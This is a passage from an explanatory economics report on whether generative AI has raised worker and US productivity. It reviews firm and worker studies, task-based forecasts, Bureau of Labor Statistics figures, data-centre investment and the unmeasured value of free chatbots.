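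Inaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), whose study Imas summarises, found a larger gain in European data. They used surveys of more than 12,000 firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average. They matched European firms with similar American ones to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of better firms to adopt it. An extra percentage point of spending on staff training added 5.9 points to the gain, and an extra point on software and data added 2.4, though firms that train their staff well may also have other strengths that help them use AI. Most of the survey years came before ChatGPT, so this is largely evidence about older AI, and it contrasts with the early losses that McElheran and colleagues found in American factories.

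Experiments on whole businesses are rare. In one, 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs received either an AI adviser based on GPT-4 or an ordinary business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no significant difference to average revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well gained about 15 percent, while weaker ones lost 8 to 10 percent.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys on AI use to Danish administrative records for 25,000 people in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made almost no difference to earnings or recorded hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. But the records do not include output, so the study leaves open whether workers were producing more. If a worker wrote twice as many reports in the same hours for the same salary, the records would not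 show it.

### Where the gains go

People use AI for only a small part of their work. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. If AI made those hours 15 percent more productive, their total output would rise by about 0.6 percent. Their staff may use it more, but Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2024) found a similar pattern among American workers overall. Users estimated that generative AI saved them 5 to 6 percent of their hours. Averaged across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4 percent, or about seven minutes a day.

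The rest of a job also limits the gain. Suppose a task takes up a share *s* of working time and AI makes it *k* times faster. If the worker must still do everything else at the old speed, output per hour becomes:

*new output per hour = old output per hour ÷ (1 − s + s/k)*

A developer who spends half the week writing code, and now writes it twice as fast, can do the same work in 75 percent of the time and so produce 33 percent more. Even if writing code took no time, output could only double, because meetings, reviews and decisions about what to build would take as long as before. For a task that takes up a fifth of the week, the limit is a 25 percent gain. Thomas Kwa of METR has applied similar reasoning to programming at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

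The formula assumes that workers need every task in fixed proportions. In practice, they can shift towards work that AI makes easier. Some Microsoft engineers, for example, reported making large changes to their code that they would never have attempted before. Gains can therefore be larger than the formula allows, but work that was not worth the effort before is probably less valuable than the work workers were already doing.

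Anthropic may be a firm where large gains on single tasks have carried over to the whole company. METR spent 11 weeks examining it in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year. However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The pace of model improvement is also not a measure of output per hour, and few firms have staff who build the tools they use.

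In most firms, somebody has to check what the AI produces. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls this a "verification tax". Unlike a spreadsheet, which can process wrong figures but does not invent arithmetic, a language model can produce a convincing falsehood. Frey (2026) argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that whoever is responsible for the result must therefore check it, which requires the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. The net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. Frey's example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion containing invented citations that the opposing lawyers found before the firm did.

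Frey's argument helps to explain why support workers gained so much, since their work is standardised and easy to evaluate. However, his main evidence that checking can eliminate the gain is METR's first trial, and METR thinks developers have since become faster with AI. Organisations can also redesign their checks, even in medicine, one of the fields where Frey expects checking to hold AI back. In Swedish breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. A trial with 105,934 women, also in Imas's review, compared this with screening supported by AI that analyses images. Screening with AI required 44 percent fewer readings, and the clinics found 338 cancers with it, compared with 262 without it.

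Frey also worries that firms will hire and train fewer beginners, and so lose the experts they need for checking. The evidence on learning is mixed. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 50 percent on a later quiz, and those without it scored 67 percent. The support workers kept some of their gains when the assistant was unavailable. They were practising a job they did all day, and they still handled the conversations themselves.

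Time saved by AI becomes extra output only if people spend it on more work. Bick and colleagues note that workers may take it as leisure. In the Danish study, 19 percent of workers at firms that provided chatbots and training reported saving more than an hour a day, but recorded hours did not fall. Some of the time went into new tasks, including overseeing the AI and fitting it into existing work.

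Finding a better use for that time is largely a manager's job, and many managers have yet to start. Peck (2026) reports in *AI's anti-change agents* that executives told Axios most companies had given workers AI tools without working out what to do next. These companies resemble the factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts.

Baslandze and colleagues found that most adopters rent their AI from outside providers and have added little capital of their own. This complicates the J-curve explanation, which depends on heavy uncounted investment inside firms, because AI's users may have made less of that investment than the model requires. More of it may be at the companies that supply the AI.

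### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists can also estimate the effect on the whole economy directly from the tasks. If AI lowers costs by 10 percent in a twentieth of the economy, total costs fall by about 0.5 percent. In general:

*TFP gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving*

Daron Acemoglu used this approach in 2024 and forecast a small gain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and forecast a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to both forecasts. Both break the affected share of the economy into two factors, the share of tasks that AI could affect and the fraction of those tasks that firms could profitably automate. They then multiply the saving on each task by labour's share of costs, because AI reduces only labour costs.

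| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Part of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 30% |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Average cost saving | 14.4% | 22.8% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Written out in full, the two calculations are:

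*Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066*

*Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068*

Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic than Acemoglu about every input, and the differences multiply. Most of the gap comes from the share of the economy affected, which is 6.5 times as large in their forecast, while their average cost saving is 1.6 times as large. Their forecast of 0.68 percentage points a year would offset more than half of the slowdown in official TFP growth after 2004, whereas Acemoglu's 0.07 points would offset about a twentieth.

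In a paper on Anthropic's website, Anton Korinek and four co-authors (2026) used a similar formula for three scenarios up to 2030, in which TFP rises by 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4 percent over six years. In the highest scenario, AI affects 30 percent of the economy, the same share as in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, but the cost of each affected task falls by more than half.

Among Acemoglu's estimates, AI agents have cast the most doubt on his figure of 20 percent for the share of the economy that AI can affect. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long human testers take to do them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling about every four months, and the new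 results show that AI is still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. An agent that can finish a long job on its own may take over work for which a chatbot could only offer suggestions, so 20 percent now looks low. Agents are still weaker where success is hard to define. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

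Better agents should also let firms profitably automate a larger share of tasks, though agents can be expensive to run. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Meta employee whose AI use over 30 days could have cost the company more than $1.4 million.

The evidence on the saving per task has changed less. If Microsoft's engineers complete 24 percent more pull requests in the same time, each takes about 19 percent less time (1 − 1/1.24). That is below even Acemoglu's 27 percent, and it doesn't count the cost of the AI. The saving could become much larger if agents did whole jobs with little checking.

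The formula covers cheaper ways of doing existing tasks but leaves out new products and faster research, so it may miss much of what AI eventually contributes. It also assumes that people whose time AI frees will find other productive work.

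## Has AI caused the recent rise in US productivity growth?

AI has probably caused a small part of the rise. Growth picked up before many people were using generative AI, and the clearest gains since then are in a few industries.

Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, government and non-profit bodies, rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure from the same agency because it reports the annualised rate for that quarter alone. Output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent in those three months, which would amount to 3.6 percent if it continued for a year. The quarterly and yearly figures together imply that growth was much slower from October to March,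 at an annualised rate of about 1.4 percent.

Quarterly figures also change after publication. The bureau reported second-quarter growth of 1.4 percent in August and again in September, according to Newsroom America. By November the estimate was 2.1 percent, according to the Chinese financial news report *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (金融界, 2026). The third-quarter figure could change as much. The next release is due on 8 December, according to Newsroom America's *BLS* (2026).

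Longer averages are more reliable. The series below differ slightly in coverage.

| Period | Growth in labour productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 2.8 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Growth has recovered about half of what it lost after 2004. It is still slightly below the 2.3 percent a year that ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) gives for 1947 to 2007, so the recent rate is high only compared with the slump. Britain and the euro area had no similar pickup, at least up to 2024, although people there could use the same chatbots. That counts somewhat against AI as the main cause, but American firms may have used AI more.

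### The case for AI

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the long-awaited gains had arrived and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, when earlier investment in intangible capital starts to raise measured productivity (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Revised statistics had just cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing, which implied that output per worker was higher than the earlier job figures had suggested. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, roughly double its average over the previous decade.

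The revision accounts for little of that growth. The 403,000 jobs it removed are about a quarter of one percent of US employment, so removing them adds about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth over the year. Productivity also grew no faster than the year before. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gives the same 2.7 percent rate for 2024, as the Labor Department reported it at the time.

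Weak hiring and steady output do not point to AI in particular either. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted that both job creation and labour force growth had been near zero in 2025. Employers may have hired few people because few new people were looking for work.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, partly agreed with Brynjolfsson in March. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article by 冯 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Furman calculated in July that labour productivity had grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. He thought AI had helped but was not necessarily the main cause, and that it might have added about half a percentage point in total over that period.

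Half a point is only about an eighth of the pickup. Six and a half years of growth at 2.1 percent raise output per hour by about 14.5 percent. At 1.5 percent, the rate from which Furman expects growth to rise, the increase would have been about 10 percent, so the pickup added a little over 4 percent to output per hour. Furman's figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is of the same order as the gains that executives reported in surveys.

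Furman also explained why the average gain is small even though some firms do well. Some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet produced more, so their productivity has fallen. Most firms have not used AI on a serious scale. Perhaps 10 percent have learned how to use it and made significant gains. He expects the others to follow, and forecasts productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year.

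By November, Furman (2026) was still cautious about the evidence. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, he sees the beginnings of a small increase in what the economy can produce, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### How to recognise each possible cause

The growth identity separates gains in efficiency from capital deepening, and utilization-adjusted TFP helps to show whether workers and machines are just busier. A change in the mix of industries is harder to see in national totals. Suppose half of all hours go to an industry that produces $50 an hour and half to one that produces $150, for an average of $100. If 2 percent of all hours move from the first industry to the second, the average rises to $102, though neither industry has become more productive. Something like this happened in 2020, when average productivity jumped as lockdowns closed restaurants and hotels, where output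 per hour is low.

| Cause | Capital deepening | Measured TFP | Utilization-adjusted TFP | Growth within industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes work more efficient | Little change | Rises | Rises | Rises most where firms use AI heavily |
| Firms buy more equipment per worker | Rises | Little change | Little change | Rises where firms install it |
| Staff and machines are busier | Little change | Rises | Little change | Rises in many industries |
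| Work moves to more productive industries | May rise | May rise | May rise | Little change |

In practice, several of these happen together. A company that buys AI servers and learns to use them well will contribute to both capital deepening and TFP growth.

### What the evidence shows

The simplest objection to AI as the main cause is timing. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve and concluded that the pickup in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the strong third quarter. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, but find that most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

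AI may still have contributed to the pickup in productivity growth, even though the pickup began before 2023. Whatever raised growth at first may have faded since, with AI taking its place. Economists have suggested several temporary causes, including the wave of new businesses after 2020 and the many workers who moved to better jobs when labour was scarce. But anyone who credits AI with the whole pickup has to explain why growth was already faster before AI could have had much effect.

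TFP is a more direct test of Brynjolfsson's claim, because in the J-curve model the harvest appears as faster growth in measured TFP. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that TFP had not driven the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and that it was falling on the figures available in July 2026. Those figures predate the third-quarter rebound and the upward revision to the second quarter, which would raise his estimate of TFP growth.

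Growth also looks weak in a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for the business cycle. Frey cites a figure of only 0.2 percent from it and describes this as labour productivity growth. But the bank's best-known series of this kind, which John Fernald developed, measures utilization-adjusted TFP. If the 0.2 percent comes from that series, it should be compared with TFP growth of 0.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2018, not with the 2.1 percent growth in labour productivity, which includes capital deepening. In that case, efficiency growth has not picked up.

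AI could be useful to the firms that have it even though TFP is weak. Those firms may still be in the early part of the J-curve, when the effort of adopting a new technology holds down measured productivity. If so, the gains could still come later, but this explanation contradicts the claim that they have already begun to appear.

Researchers can also look for AI's effects by comparing industries. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted US industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. The most exposed group includes information, finance, and professional and business services, while the least exposed includes construction, transport and hotels. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, but it may have been growing faster there already for other reasons. A gap that widened after ChatGPT's release would be better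 evidence of AI's effect, but Soto and his co-authors found that the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time.

Data for broad groups can hide a change in one industry, though. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per hour in that sector has grown far more quickly since generative AI arrived than it did before, and has pulled well ahead of the national average. The sector includes software, where programmers have taken up AI quickly, so one would expect to see gains in this sector first. The sector is also small, which limits its effect on national growth. If an industry produces a twentieth of national output, a rise of 5 percentage points in its productivity growth raises national growth by only about a quarter of a point.

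Some of the sector's gains may also come from selling AI. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. If these companies earn more per employee than other software firms, their growth raises the sector's average even if nobody at the other firms works any faster. That extra output is real, but it isn't evidence that using AI makes workers more productive.

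Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City likewise traced most of the national pickup to a few industries. A general purpose technology should eventually raise productivity in many industries, so gains concentrated in a few are consistent with an early stage of AI adoption. They are equally consistent with those industries having had several good years for reasons unrelated to AI.

Even within industries, the answer depends on the method. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, has no separate entry for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* estimates its effects indirectly. The study's main model links AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but this result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful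 relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the whole economy.

### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

Companies' spending on AI has clearly affected the US economy. Furman puts spending on data centres, including the computers and communications equipment inside them, at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the total from 2025 to 2032 will be $10.3 trillion, a larger share of the economy than the railway boom took. Such spending does not necessarily explain much of the recent growth.

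Furman tested this with FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumed that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Imports are subtracted when calculating GDP, so the purchase adds nothing to it. On these assumptions, the extra spending had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Adding the rise in AI share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

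This extra demand could raise measured productivity a little, since firms meet some new orders by working their existing staff harder. With unemployment 0.3 points lower, about 0.3 percent more people are in work. If total output is 0.6 percent higher, output per worker is up by about 0.3 percent. Since the boom began in mid-2024, the gain is little more than 0.1 points a year, and less per hour if people also worked longer. It would disappear if the boom ended. The estimate is also inferred from a single model, which Furman himself warns against treating as the truth.

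Furman's simulation leaves out a second effect of the equipment. A server imported from Taiwan adds nothing to GDP when a company buys it, but it adds to the American capital stock. Computing equipment becomes obsolete and loses value quickly, so suppose each dollar of it has to earn 30 cents a year to cover that loss and a normal return. An extra stock worth 1 percent of GDP would then add about 0.3 percent to output, which would count as capital deepening in the growth identity.

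The growth-accounting identity includes a contribution from new servers because the company owns them, even if they are not yet producing enough output to match. The shortfall lowers TFP, so a company that installs equipment well ahead of its customers' demand can make the economy look less efficient. This may be one reason for weak TFP during a building boom, though nobody has shown how much of the weakness it explains.

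Capital deepening elsewhere may also have slowed. By Furman's figures, private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Spending on new factories fell 22 percent in a year, adjusted for construction costs. This is partly because strong demand for data centres keeps interest rates higher than they would otherwise be, which makes other projects more expensive.

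Equipment is sometimes imported in one quarter and installed in another, which adds noise to short-run growth figures. Soto and colleagues estimated how much software, data centres, power facilities and computers added to GDP growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026. The contribution was meaningful but varied considerably between quarters, because surges in imported equipment offset much of the investment. This is another reason not to read much into the 3.6 percent figure for a single quarter.

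### Do free chatbots hide part of the gain?

GDP counts what people pay, and many people pay nothing for AI. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson tried to measure the missing value. They asked American users how much they would have to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. The average was $98 a month, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year across about 82 million users.

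This value was about a third of a percent of US GDP in 2024. If nearly all of it had appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's release, counting it would have added about 0.17 percentage points a year to growth. AI has improved and spread since then, so the value has probably increased. But people tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, which inflates answers to this kind of question. GDP also already includes some of the benefit, because people use chatbots for paid work.

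A bigger problem is that unmeasured value cannot explain a rise in measured output. If free AI services are valuable, living standards have improved more than the figures suggest, but the rise in measured productivity still needs another explanation. Free services can even reduce measured output. When someone translates a letter with a free chatbot instead of paying a translator, GDP falls even though the letter still gets translated.

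Paid AI is also hard to measure. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Suppose a subscription goes from $20 to $24 a month when it gains an AI assistant. If the assistant is worth the extra $4 to customers, they are getting 20 percent more software for 20 percent more money. A statistician who misses the improvement will record the whole price increase as inflation and no growth in output.
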